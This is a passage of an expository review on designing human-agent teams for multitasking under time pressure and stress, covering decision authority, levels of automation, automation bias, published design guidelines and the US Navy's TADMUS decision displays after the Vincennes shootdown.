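# Designing human-agent teams for multitasking under stress, and displays that keep decisions with the human

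## Operators, agents and decision authority: the basic concepts

A human-agent team consists of at least one person and at least one software agent whose tasks depend on each other. The agent may drive a robot or exist only as a program on a screen, but it forms plans or acts towards a goal with some independence. Designers use such teams where one person has several things to watch and little time, as in naval command, robot convoys, missile defence or the dispatching of airliners. They want the agent to take over part of the work while the person keeps making the decisions, which is surprisingly hard to achieve.

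*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes simulated convoy missions from the US Army Research Laboratory. One operator supervised an unmanned ground vehicle, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats on every side of their own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, an agent suggested a new route. Suppose messages also need answers and the convoy will reach the turning in forty seconds. If there is time to look at the agent's route, the operator can accept, change or reject it.

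In that scene, the operator supervises the agent and answers for the outcome. The vehicles, the threat watch and the messages create workload, which is the mental demand of the tasks relative to what this operator can handle. The turning adds time pressure. Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands that a person feels exceed their means of coping, so two operators with the same forty seconds may experience quite different amounts of it. To judge the route, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening (a vehicle has stopped), understanding it (the road ahead is impassable) and projecting what comes next (the column will bunch up in the open).

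Some researchers object to the word "team". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", because people who hear "teammate" may expect too much of a program and lose sight of who is in control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) keeps the word. It argues that an agent, unlike a map that a soldier relies on, can have a role of its own that depends on the soldier's. It adds that teammates need not be equal in authority. Most of the literature puts the human in charge, partly because people bear the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they perform better when the work engages them.

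### Formal and effective authority

Decision authority is the right and the practical ability to choose, change or refuse an action before it takes effect. An operator can easily have one without the other. The right, or formal authority, comes from rank, regulation or a job description, and the convoy operator has it throughout the mission. The ability, or effective authority, depends on what the operator can do at the time. If the operator spends thirty-five of the forty seconds on a message, they still have the right to refuse the route but no longer have time to assess it.

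A NATO working group asked what a person needs for meaningful control over an AI system. Boardman and Butcher (2019), as summarised by the National Academies committee, listed five conditions: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with the system and alter what it does, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. Freedom of choice is close to formal authority, while the other four are practical conditions.

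Two air crashes show that formal authority is of little use to pilots who cannot tell what the automation is doing or override it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes the loss of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya in April 1994. During the approach, the copilot accidentally engaged "go around" mode. The autopilot then applied pitch trim to make the aircraft climb while the pilots used the elevator to try to land. The pilots still had formal authority, but they could not work out that the trim was opposing them, and the autopilot, as then designed, did not let them override it by pushing against the control stick. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

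Two years earlier, the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg had a working control and lacked only the knowledge of which mode was active. They meant to program a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but in the active mode the same entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

Responsibility tends to stay with the person even when the practical conditions for exercising it are gone. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a paper on pilot control, calls changing the person's role from active controller to passive monitor a problematic design choice, especially where society still holds the monitor responsible for what the system does.

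### Consent, veto and levels of automation

Designers can build the operator's authority into the system in two basic ways. Under consent, the agent waits for the operator's approval, while under veto it acts unless the operator stops it in time. The two produce different results when the operator does nothing. If the convoy operator is busy with a message, a consent system keeps the vehicles on the old route and a veto system turns them onto the new one. The safer option depends on whether a delay or a wrong turn would do more harm.

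A veto suits cases where waiting could be fatal. In Barnes and colleagues' example of an incoming missile, the operator can override the automation up to a critical time limit, after which the defence system acts by itself. The drawback is that a mistake goes through if the operator merely fails to act, and automation makes such omissions more likely. Olson reports that as automated systems took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in when they should have.

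Air traffic control has a form of veto too. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied proposals that would let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and turn the controller into a "manager of exceptions". That controller has to decide how long to wait before stepping in. Intervening early may disrupt a plan that would have worked, but waiting too long may leave too little time to sort out the conflict.

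Operators can miss problems even when automation needs their consent to act. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each scenario contained a conflict, in which either the goals within the clearance were incompatible or the automation carried out the clearance in the wrong way. Although the pilots were trained professionals with an explicit right to refuse, they often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed action go ahead. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out the clearance, which an operator can catch only by knowing what the machine is about to do.

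Consent and veto are two points on a longer scale. Much of the research speaks of automation, a wider term than agent, which covers any machine or software doing work that a person could do. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels of it, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Consent is the fifth level and veto, with a limited time to object, the sixth. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension. They divided a task into four stages, and a designer can set a different level for each:

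- gathering information (sensors report a stationary vehicle)
- analysing it (software works out that the column will be late)
- choosing an action (the agent proposes a route)
- carrying it out (the vehicles turn)

The distinction matters for design because the risk of automation differs by stage. Barnes and colleagues consider filtering information a good candidate for automation, but think that choosing an action with serious consequences usually needs human oversight. The National Academies committee likewise expects the least harm from AI that helps people understand events, and the most from AI that completes a whole function, from data to action. But an operator who makes every choice personally still relies on the information that earlier stages let through. If the filter drops the one report that counts against the new route, an operator with full authority over the decision will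 still wrongly approve it.

Researchers disagree about how useful levels of automation are. Critics, including the US Defense Science Board, have called them unscientific and said that they treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, two human-factors researchers, reply that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let experimenters vary one thing at a time. They add that either the system (adaptive automation) or the operator (adaptable automation) can change the level during a mission. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing performance data can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and ask why design guidance still relies on a model with such questionable predictive value. The levels are hard to do without as a vocabulary, but they leave out most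 of what effective authority requires. For example, one system at the "consent" level may give the operator two seconds to decide, while another gives two minutes.

### Several tasks at once

One reason tasks interfere with each other is that they compete for the same mental resources. The standard account comes from Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-stage model. In his theory, two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense, the same kind of mental code (words or spatial layout) or the same kind of response. The convoy operator cannot read a message and the text that explains a route at the same time. A spoken message leaves the eyes free for the map, but it still competes with the explanation for the capacity to handle words.

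People respond more slowly and make more errors after switching tasks, because they have to recall the goal and rules of the new task and set aside those of the old one. Advance warning reduces these effects but does not eliminate them. After an interruption, people also have to find their place again, which is harder if they were interrupted in the middle of a step than at the end of one.

Engineers have tried to calculate how many vehicles one person can supervise. They use two quantities, which Barnes and colleagues explain. Neglect time (*N*) is how long a vehicle can run without attention, and interaction time (*I*) is how long it then needs attention. An operator who attends to vehicles in strict rotation can serve 1 + *N*/*I* of them. In an invented example, if each vehicle runs alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can serve five. If every switch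 between vehicles also takes five seconds, each visit uses 20 seconds of a 75-second cycle, and the operator can serve only three. Switching time always reduces capacity. Barnes and colleagues point out that such calculations help only when demands arrive on a predictable schedule, which they do not in combat.

An agent that takes over some of the tasks often lightens the operator's load. But the National Academies committee also lists a multitasking effect, in which automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention elsewhere, so they are less likely to be watching the automation when it goes wrong.

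### Time pressure and stress

A decision can be modelled as a gradual collection of evidence, in which a person gathers signs for and against each option and acts once the balance reaches a threshold. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) uses this model to explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A deadline may lower the threshold, so the person decides sooner and on less evidence. Time pressure also narrows attention to the most conspicuous cues and makes people rely more on intuition and rules of thumb.

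Stress has similar effects and adds others. It can impair memory, narrow attention, reduce the number of alternatives a person considers and strengthen commitment to the first choice. Merely expecting time pressure can also cause stress. Neerincx and colleagues draw these effects from earlier literature and give no figures for their size, so the findings are more useful for identifying possible effects than for judging how serious they are.

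Commitment to a first choice is particularly important in a human-agent team because the agent may supply that choice. If an agent displays a route before the operator has thought of one, an operator under stress might defend it as stubbornly as a plan of their own. This is an inference from work on stress and would need to be tested with agents.

Narrowed attention can sometimes help. People with long experience develop shortcuts for picking out the few cues that matter, and Neerincx and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that such shortcuts can beat careful analysis in volatile and uncertain conditions. An experienced convoy commander, for example, may reject a route at a glance because the road runs below a ridge. But people need practice at the specific task to develop these shortcuts. Olson describes "inert knowledge", which pilots acquired in training but cannot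 retrieve when they need it in flight, most often for procedures they seldom perform. Operators face the same problem in taking over from an agent that rarely fails, because they seldom have to do it.

Laboratory studies often run workload, time pressure and stress together, although researchers raise and measure them in different ways:

| | How researchers raise it | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
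| Workload | More vehicles, faster events, a second task | Questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX; performance on the second task; pupil size |
| Time pressure | A countdown or a shorter deadline, often with a penalty for lateness | Time available compared with time the task normally takes; ratings of feeling hurried |
| Stress | A speech and mental arithmetic before stern judges; a hand in ice water; the threat of a mild electric shock | Cortisol in saliva, heart rate, skin conductance, anxiety questionnaires |

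The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) is the most common of these instruments in research on human-agent teams. After a task, participants rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also choose which scale mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average.

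Two of the six NASA-TLX scales touch on time pressure and strain, but the overall score does not measure stress, since a person can work very hard on an absorbing task and feel fine. Bodily measures of stress also have weaknesses. Heart rate rises with movement and mental effort as well as stress, and cortisol peaks about twenty minutes or more after the event that triggers it, which is too late to be of much use in studying a single forty-second decision. If an experiment speeds up events and NASA-TLX scores rise, it has therefore shown an effect on workload, but its participants may or may not have been under stress.

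### Automation bias and the automation conundrum

Operators might compensate for these problems if they knew when they had lost situation awareness, but mostly they do not. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's situation awareness as measured by tests and their own judgment of it. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. Both can be true, as she notes, because a driver who is free to look around sees more at some moments and less at others, but the driver cannot tell which moments are which.

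Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Laziness is part of the explanation, but Endsley argues that people also tend to start from the recommendation and then look for information that bears on it, which favours whatever confirms it. Their check is then no longer independent of the recommendation. Experimenters test for the bias by making the agent wrong on some trials and counting how often the operator accepts the bad advice (incorrect acceptances) or rejects it (correct rejections). An operator who rejected everything would score perfectly on those trials, so a fair test also counts how often operators reject good advice.

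Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, named the underlying problem the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and to be able to take over when they must. More automation can mean more functions, longer periods, higher levels or longer sequences of tasks. For example, after an agent has proposed fifty good routes for a convoy, its operator has reason to spend the time on messages instead of checking the next one. The operator gradually loses track of the convoy and gets out of practice at planning routes by hand, and may then miss a bad route. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described much of this in 1983 as the "ironies of automation".

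Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can still make a system safer overall, though by less than the gain in reliability suggests. Suppose an agent errs in one case out of 100 and its operator catches 90% of the errors, so that ten errors get through in every 10,000 cases. A better agent errs in one case out of 1,000, but its operator has stopped watching closely and catches 20%, so eight get through. The agent makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only a fifth. A designer who assumed that the operator would still catch 90% would have expected one. These numbers are again only an illustration, and designers have to measure the real catch rates for each system by experiment.

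Accident records are consistent with this effect but don't establish its size. One study that Endsley cites reviewed accidents at the major airlines from 1972 to 2013 and counted 26 in which the crew had serious trouble working out what the automation was doing. A count like this can't include the accidents that automation prevented.

The National Academies committee found that keeping the human partly involved, through intermediate levels of automation, gives operators better situation awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problem. A more transparent display shows more of the agent's actions, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty, which a common model divides into three levels. According to the committee, this transparency helps only once the operator's attention is on the agent. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous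 and away from the centre of their vision. If a convoy operator is reading a message when the bad route comes up, a good explanation won't help until something makes the operator look at it.

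## What published guidelines tell designers

Several groups of researchers have turned the findings on workload, stress and automation into advice for designers. *Human–Agent Teaming for Multirobot Control* (Chen and Barnes, 2014) reviews the human-factors literature on intelligent systems for the US Army Research Laboratory. One of its themes is keeping decision authority with humans. It also covers how one person supervises several robots, appropriate trust, situation awareness, and individual differences that may affect teamwork with agents, such as spatial ability, attention control and gaming experience.

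In the laboratory's 2017 report, Barnes and colleagues explain how an agent can act on its own without taking over the operator's authority. They compare it to a soldier, who stays subordinate to a commander but may show initiative if the soldier understands the intent of the orders. An agent in a convoy can likewise keep the vehicles at the right distance or avoid a collision without waiting for permission. It can also detect an object and leave the operator to judge what the object means. The operator can take back control in an emergency, for example to prevent fire on friendly troops. Protocols specify who has precedence in each situation. In adaptive systems, the operator agrees to these protocols before the mission in a kind of contract.

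Under such a contract, the operator makes part of the decision in advance by choosing how the agent should treat a whole class of events, and sees each event only after the agent has acted. This suits collisions, which software can define by distance and speed. It suits a condition such as "the road has become too dangerous" much less, because two people who accept those words in advance may still disagree about a particular road.

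The same tension appears in the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, which McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote for MITRE, an organisation that runs research centres for the US government. The guide requires automation to stay subordinate to the operator at all times, and not to prevent the operator from exceeding normal operating limits when the operator thinks that necessary. Yet it also says designers should consider giving the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. McDermott and colleagues warn that the requirements may contradict each other, because they do not expect any one system to meet them all. Engineers who choose from the list therefore have to decide for themselves when the operator or the automation should have final authority.

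Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) are stricter in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. Their fourteen heuristics are short rules for designing and checking systems in which people and machines share a task. Under one of them, "defer to people", users can override the automation in any situation. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Read literally, this heuristic would rule out the missile-defence arrangement in which the operator can no longer intervene after a critical time limit.

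Deference also means that the automation should not sway people's judgment unduly. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how assertive they are. The mildest show information neutrally or highlight part of it. Next come recommendations, then interruptions that the user must acknowledge, then "hard stops" that block work until the user meets some condition, and finally takeover by the machine. They advise designers to use assertiveness sparingly, because a wrong message does more damage when it is forceful. They count a filter that removes irrelevant reports as at least moderately assertive because the software has already selected what users see, even though many users would hardly notice it.

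### Six guidelines for teams short of time

Neerincx and colleagues focus on what happens to a team as time runs out. Their six guidelines are about planning teamwork, but each affects what the operator's display should show. An invented example can illustrate the guidelines. A river is rising towards a town, and a coordinator in the emergency centre directs four boat crews, two drones and a fleet of buses while taking calls from the hospital and the mayor. An agent reads the river gauges, forecasts the water level and proposes where to send the boats, drones and buses.

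Anticipation comes first, because people who recognise a development late have fewer options. The team needs forecasts of the event and of its own workload and resources, so that it can act before it runs short. At 15:50, the agent forecasts that the only bridge out of the riverside district will flood at 16:40. The buses need 25 minutes to clear the district, so the coordinator must order the evacuation by 16:15. A good display would show that deadline as well as the water level. McDermott and colleagues add that predictions should come with their uncertainty, which can change the decision. If the bridge could flood as early as 16:20, the safe deadline is 15:55, and the coordinator has 5 minutes to give the order instead of 25.

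A division of work that suits the first quiet hour of a flood may overload one person later. Under the guideline on adaptive task allocation, planners therefore specify how the agent's autonomy will change with urgency, workload and the need for human involvement. When more than ten rescue requests are open, for example, the agent might schedule refuelling and sandbag deliveries by itself, while the coordinator still chooses which streets to evacuate. The display would have to show which tasks have been reassigned. Neerincx and colleagues cite one study in a realistic command-and-control setting that found efficiency gains from adaptive allocation.

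Jalaeian and colleagues prefer to let people raise or lower their own involvement at the pace the work requires. They also want the remaining workload to be light enough that people are not forced to rely on the automation. Otherwise the coordinator will be held responsible for deliveries they had no time to check.

Prepared routines spare people from having to invent a plan under stress, when that is hardest. They include rules of thumb, checklists and rehearsals in simulated emergencies. They also include plays, which are plan templates that an operator calls and the agent fills in. In the flood, the coordinator might call the play "evacuate the riverside", choose a deadline and let the agent assign the buses. Neerincx also lists support for switching between tasks as a useful aid. If a call from the hospital interrupts the coordinator, the display could mark the step where they left off.

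Several of MITRE's requirements deal with prepared plans that may not fit the case at hand. The operator should be able to add constraints, supply facts that the algorithm lacks and explore "what if" questions. The agent should offer options that really differ from each other, and the operator should be able to produce their own without its help. McDermott and colleagues quote a military planner who wanted to override a computed route because a dry creek bed might be impassable after three days of rain. The flood coordinator may well have similar local knowledge, and if the system has no place to enter it, the coordinator can only accept or reject the whole plan.

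The fourth guideline, on adaptable information and execution, addresses information overload. Neerincx and colleagues recommend "dosed" information, meaning that the interface adjusts what it presents to the user's attention and situation. They combine this with work agreements, which settle in advance who reports what to whom and how much an agent may do without being asked. While the coordinator is on the phone to the hospital, the agent could hold back news of sandbags but pass on a report of people on a roof. The agreement might also require boat crews to report every ten minutes, so that a missed report would suggest a problem.

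Dosing messages is risky because the agent may hold back the wrong one. Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to organise data without reducing it, so that users can see the overall picture and the details together. They recommend simple numbers, icons and pop-ups for simple, predictable situations, and graphs that stay on the screen for complex, uncertain ones. A flood is complex and uncertain, so the gauge readings should stay visible throughout, though the agent could delay the sound that announces a message.

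The guideline on trust calibration is meant to keep people in a hurry from accepting or rejecting an agent's advice without thinking. It recommends explanations within the normal flow of work and "reflective dialogues", in which an agent prompts people to question its output or consider other interpretations. For example, if the agent proposes keeping the bridge open but one of its gauges has sent nothing for half an hour, the display could show the missing readings next to the proposal and ask whether a crew at the bridge can confirm the level.

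Other guidelines call for more specific information about reliability. In MITRE's example, users of a targeting system learn that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 guidelines for agents based on large language models (LLMs), which take instructions in ordinary language and can use other software to carry them out. Under these guidelines, agents should explain their capabilities and limits at the start and show data sources and uncertainty later.

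None of this helps if the agent is wrong and nothing in its own data shows it. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore want the display to reveal mismatches between the automation and the world even when the automation cannot detect them. For example, if debris jams a river gauge, the agent may report with high confidence that the river level is steady. Showing a drone picture of the bridge beside the forecast would let the coordinator see the mistake.

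The last guideline is to monitor performance, collaboration and team members' condition continuously. Under prolonged time pressure, people may sacrifice rest, take more risks or give up too much accuracy for speed. Neerincx and colleagues want the results used to adjust the plan, and recommend short briefings and debriefings as well as automatic measurement. If the coordinator spent twenty seconds on each proposal at noon and now approves each one in two seconds, the agent could suggest a short review with the deputy.

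Yurrita and colleagues address their guidelines to the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the organisation around them. Organisations, for instance, should provide training and periodically audit the teams. Giving some of the work to people outside the control room is useful because a coordinator cannot learn the agent's weak points or review its past mistakes during a flood.

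### How researchers derived and tested the guidelines

All four sets start from published research. They differ in who commented on the drafts and in what those people had to do:

| Guidelines | Basis | Feedback or trial |
|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues: ten themes with general requirements | Research literature | A pilot of the related evaluation questionnaire on one prototype |
| Jalaeian and colleagues: fourteen heuristics | 120 articles | Eight and then thirteen design practitioners applied drafts to real designs |
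| Yurrita and colleagues: 24 guidelines | A workshop with 15 experts; 93 empirical papers | Ten more experts applied drafts to imagined failures |
| Neerincx and colleagues: six guidelines | Research literature; two expert workshops | No trial reported |

Yurrita and colleagues describe their procedure in the most detail. Their 15 workshop participants watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that performs tasks on websites, and discussed what it would need to work in a team. The researchers then found 241 papers in one computing library, kept 93 and extracted 481 recommendations from them. Few studies of teams with LLM agents existed in July 2025, so they included research on people working with language models more generally. They condensed all this into 27 guidelines and later merged some, leaving 24.

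For the evaluation, each of the ten new experts read about a failure involving a health, coding, legal or travel assistant and tried to use the guidelines to think of ways to prevent it. The researchers discarded one person's answers because their quality dropped, perhaps from fatigue. The others generally found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work but had more doubts about the travel assistant, and one asked who the team was supposed to be. All 25 participants in the project worked at academic institutions. The experts' answers show that specialists can understand the guidelines and think of actions that follow from them, but not that a team using them makes fewer mistakes.

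The trials of the joint activity heuristics were more practical. The second round tested the heuristics as a checklist for designers. Thirteen practitioners, with between one and 25 years of experience, each examined two technologies and rated from 1 to 5 how well the design followed each heuristic. They explained their ratings and commented on the wording. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics' usefulness and validity still need empirical evaluation in practice.

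MITRE's approach depends on engineers adapting general requirements from the literature to each system. They interview at least three to five experienced people per job, ideally for 90 minutes each, sort the interviewees' statements under the ten themes, and write specific requirements from them. For an automated telescope, a general requirement that the operator can redirect the automation might become a requirement that the operator can change the scanning pattern or intervene when the dome starts to close.

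McDermott and colleagues tried their evaluation questionnaire in 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. It uncovered design faults, including that plays started by the agent appeared in a list and users had to find out why. The answers became shorter and less useful as the questionnaire went on, so the team now recommends an interview instead. The pilot did not test whether operators performed better on systems that met the requirements than on systems that did not.

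Neerincx and colleagues combined their literature analysis with two workshops, the second with 21 international experts. They do not report testing the six guidelines on operators, and they list better evaluation methods and more realistic studies among the remaining challenges. Neerincx is an author of about a third of the works they cite, which is natural given his long career in the field, but it means that the guidelines partly reflect one research group's approach.

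The sets of guidelines overlap on many points, including visible reasoning, predictable behaviour and the operator's ability to redirect the agent. The sets are not independent, so this overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the MITRE guide to support several heuristics, including the one on predictability. Yurrita and colleagues gave their workshop participants two earlier sets of guidelines to start from. Both groups also cite the same 2004 paper by the psychologist Gary Klein and others on how to make automation a "team player".

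Individual recommendations may have good experimental support, as some in the Army reports do, but that does not mean they work together. In the flood, a forecast, an explanation, a reflective question and a short team review could each improve a decision, but the coordinator would have to fit all of them into the same few minutes.

### Where the guidelines conflict

The clearest conflict is between explaining proposals and saving time. If six proposals arrive in the five minutes before the evacuation deadline and each explanation takes 40 seconds to read, reading them takes four of those minutes. Barnes and colleagues report that in the Army's simulated convoys, short text explanations reduced misuse of the automation, while superfluous information worsened performance. One participant in Yurrita and colleagues' workshop did not want an explanation for every click.

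Researchers also disagree about how explanations affect people who have time to read them. Jalaeian and colleagues expect that seeing how the automation reached its answer can reduce overconfidence when the answer matches what the user already thought. Some of the experts who evaluated the LLM guidelines feared that step-by-step explanations and lists of sources would instead make people rely on agents too much. Yurrita and colleagues responded by changing "explanations" to "information" in their guideline on checking output. Neither group tested its expectation, and the effect probably depends on whether the explanation contains something the user can check. For example, "Gauge 3 has sent no data since 15:20" gives the coordinator a reason to look again, while a fluent paragraph on why the bridge is safe may only reassure them.

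Designers can ease the conflict by giving some explanations in advance. Jalaeian and colleagues distinguish global explanations, of how a system generally works and when it fails, from local explanations of a particular decision. The coordinator can learn the global explanations in training. During the flood, the display then has to show only the local fact most likely to change the decision, with further detail on request.

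Reflective dialogues are harder to fit in. Neerincx and colleagues consider them particularly valuable under time pressure, when people have the least time for them. A designer could save them for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as sending the last buses to one district. Another possibility, from the LLM workshop, is to have the agent consult the user only when it is uncertain. But that would not protect against the jammed gauge, because the agent is not uncertain about it.

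The second conflict is between monitoring operators and protecting their privacy. An agent that adapts to workload has to estimate it. MITRE's requirements include watching for signs of overload and modelling the operator's work to decide when to interrupt, but none of its general requirements deals with the operator's privacy. Neerincx and colleagues go further and recommend monitoring stress and health. They acknowledge that tracking workload may conflict with privacy, and suggest work agreements and design methods that take personal values into account.

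Bodily measurements are the most intrusive, and a boat crew's heart rates would reflect lifting sandbags as well as stress. The agent can get some idea of workload from the number of open requests and unanswered calls, without recording anyone's body. But an employer could still use such records to judge staff. A coordinator who expects that may leave each proposal on the screen for a while before approving it, and approval times would then no longer show how carefully anyone had checked.

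Under the heuristics of Jalaeian and colleagues, operators could decide for themselves when to hand over work, which would be more private. But people are poor judges of their own situation awareness, so an overloaded coordinator may hand over too late. A team could compromise by showing the workload estimate only to the coordinator, deleting it after the shift and banning its use in staff appraisals. If the system also uses the estimate to move tasks to the agent, the coordinator should know that.

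Adaptation also conflicts with predictability. MITRE's requirements are that an agent behave as the operator expects under all circumstances, but also that it change its behaviour with the demands on the operator. Suppose the agent normally waits for approval before sending buses, but sends them by itself once eleven rescue requests are open. The coordinator, who has not noticed the change, tells the mayor that the buses are still at the depot. The A320 crew near Strasbourg made the same kind of error about which mode was active.

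Agreeing on the triggers beforehand and announcing each change make adaptation more predictable. Jalaeian and colleagues want the display to always show the current mode, its goals and the conditions for leaving it. If the agent takes over a task above ten open requests and hands it back at ten, control may switch back and forth every minute. The designer can prevent this by having the agent keep the task until the number falls below six.

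Alternatively, the operator can make every change, as in adaptable automation. This prevents unexpected changes but gives the operator another decision to make when they are busiest. The agent could propose the change and let the coordinator confirm it with one button, although this brings back the risk that the coordinator will approve it without thinking.

Learning agents make the problem worse, because their behaviour can change between emergencies. Yurrita and colleagues want agents and people to learn from past interactions, and their guidelines also cover changes from system updates. Office workers who use an agent every day can get used to small changes as they occur. A flood coordinator who last worked with the agent two years ago would meet all the changes at once, so the town would do better to freeze the agent's behaviour before the flood season and run an exercise with that version.

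## The US Navy's decision displays after the Vincennes shootdown

In the 1990s the US Navy developed displays to help officers decide, within a few minutes, whether an approaching aircraft meant to attack. Unlike most of the published guidelines, these displays were tested in trials with experienced operators. The work followed two mistaken decisions. In 1987, the captain of USS Stark judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat and did not fire on it. The aircraft attacked the ship, and 37 of the crew died. In 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf after judging it to be a threat, and all 290 people aboard died.

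Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) report in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that five people in the Vincennes's combat information centre, each at a separate display, said the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. The displays gave its current altitude but not its earlier ones, so an officer had to remember an old figure and compare it with the new one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew had three minutes and 40 seconds for the whole decision.

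The lack of a trace explains how the crew could overlook the climb, but not why five people reported a descent. The Navy's official investigation, the Fogarty report, suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "an unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Five psychologists who testified before Congress said that predictable failings of judgment under intense stress, made worse by complex technology, had clearly contributed. Both explanations were reconstructions, made without measurements of the crew's stress.

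The Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) lists its five objectives: to define and measure the critical decisions, to examine how stress affects them, and to develop principles for decision support, for displays, and for training and simulation. The display researchers focused on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who interpret a possible threat and choose the ship's response.

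### Errors with the existing displays

The researchers first looked for where decisions went wrong on ships' existing equipment. They simulated a cruiser's consoles on six networked computers and wrote scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. In these, friendly countries had reasons to change sides, and so many countries owned Western equipment that an aircraft's type did not reveal whose it was. Aircraft flew towards the ship and ignored its warnings. At the end they flew away, as they often do in real encounters, and the officers never learned what the pilots had intended.

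This realism made performance hard to score, because there was no right outcome. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) therefore looked at how teams reached their decisions, and counted 148 errors in ten pilot sessions. The most common was losing track of the overall tactical picture (33 cases), followed by failing to act on a message from within the team (21) and being slow to notice or respond to an important contact (15). Some useful actions did not fit this scoring. For example, a ship can change course to see whether an approaching aircraft turns to follow it. Only one team did this, but Hutchins and Kowalski did not think they could penalize the others for not doing it.

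In the pilot sessions, the two senior officers' decisions also depended on how well the rest of the team passed on information. For the main baseline study, the researchers filled the four supporting positions with naval personnel who worked for the experiment. Six pairs of active-duty officers took the two senior roles. Each pair played four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention among ordinary air and sea traffic. Hutchins and colleagues counted an error as tactically significant if it might lead to loss of life or serious political embarrassment. They found a mean of 14 such errors across the six teams and four scenarios, with a range of nine to 22. On average, the officers carried out only half the actions their rules of engagement required.

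Most errors were omissions. Some officers took no defensive action even after an approaching aircraft was close enough to launch a weapon. Others forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, or dismissed one because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although its missiles could still reach them. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, add that officers confused tracks (aircraft or vessels that the ship's sensors are following) with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. Officers also tended to keep their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

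The officers wrongly fired on aircraft only twice, both times on Mirage F-1 fighters. The reviewers objected that the officers had not identified one aircraft and had not warned the other before firing, but did not necessarily object to the shooting itself. The study therefore reproduced the confusion aboard the Vincennes much better than the final mistake. Hutchins and colleagues attribute most of the errors to limits of memory and attention. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by matching the errors to the psychological literature, since the study had no easier condition for comparison.

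### Recognising a pattern and building an explanation

Experienced people with little time seldom list all the options, score each on several criteria and pick the best, though designers of earlier decision aids often assumed that good decision-makers work this way. Researchers analysed 14 real incidents aboard Aegis cruisers like the Vincennes and identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were assessments of the situation and 80 were choices of action. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers made about 87% of the assessments by recognising a familiar pattern and the other 13% by constructing a story to explain the facts. They compared several options in only 5% of the choices of action.

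Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions describes the more common way of deciding. An officer recognizes a situation as similar to one they know, and recalls what to expect, which signs to watch and which action has worked before. If the case is slightly unusual, the officer imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems before ordering it.

Recognition works less well when the signs conflict. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many threatening and harmless aircraft fly in between. Officers with complete data would consider about a dozen such variables, and two or three are seldom enough to tell whether an aircraft is a threat. In such cases, people turn to explanation-based reasoning, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie described in studies of jurors. Jurors arrange the evidence into a story, fill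 its gaps with assumptions and choose the verdict that fits the story best.

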